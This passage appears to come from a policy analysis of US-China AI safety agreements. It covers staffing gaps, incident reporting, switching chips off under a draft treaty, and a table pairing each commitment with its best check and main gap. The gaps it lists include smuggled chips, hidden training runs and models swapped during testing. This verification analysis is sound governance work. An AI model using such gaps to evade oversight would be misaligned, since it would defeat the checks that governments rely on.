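Both governments are short of people for this work. Avellar and Grunewald describe the American bureau that enforces chip controls as under-resourced and dependent on outdated technology. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the US government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has wider powers over its companies but divides those powers among several ministries, and it has no single specialist body for AI safety.

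Lee and Hedlin note that the incident channel also depends on companies reporting to their own governments first, and that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to do so. Washington could therefore break a promise to report incidents without knowing it.

When inspectors cannot be sure what chips are doing, the remaining option is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than working out what a running chip is doing. But idle chips earn nothing, so both governments would accept this only if they feared the technology more than the lost income.

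The table matches the commitments that the two governments have made, or might make, with the best check available for each.

| Commitment | Best available check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Domestic reporting rules, and each side's own detection of intrusions | Silence may mean no incident or a hidden one |
| Keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Published law and doctrine, and intelligence | Neither side will show its command system |
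| Involve humans in major military actions | Comparing the number of strikes with the number of operators, and approval records after a disputed strike | One changed setting removes the human |
| Compare methods for testing models | None needed, since each side sees what the other shares | A government can ignore the results |
| Test models before release | Repeating agreed tests on a fingerprinted model inside protected hardware | The company may use a different model, or never release its strongest |
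| Keep models from helping with weapons of mass destruction | Downloading and testing published models | Closed models, and copies that others have altered |
| Protect trained models from theft | Security audits by outsiders whom the company accepts | A thief may leave no trace |
| Leave nuclear command systems alone | Each side's defenders watch their own networks | Spying looks like preparation for sabotage |
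| Cap training at 10²⁷ operations | Chip registry, random inspections, power meters and satellites | Smuggled or rented chips, and yearly efficiency gains |
| Cap training at 10²⁴ operations | Registry of nearly all AI chips, with continuous monitoring | A forbidden run fits in a few shipping containers |
| Ban superintelligence or fully automated AI research | A compute cap as a substitute, with interviews and whistleblowers | Nobody can see from outside what a model can do or who did the research |
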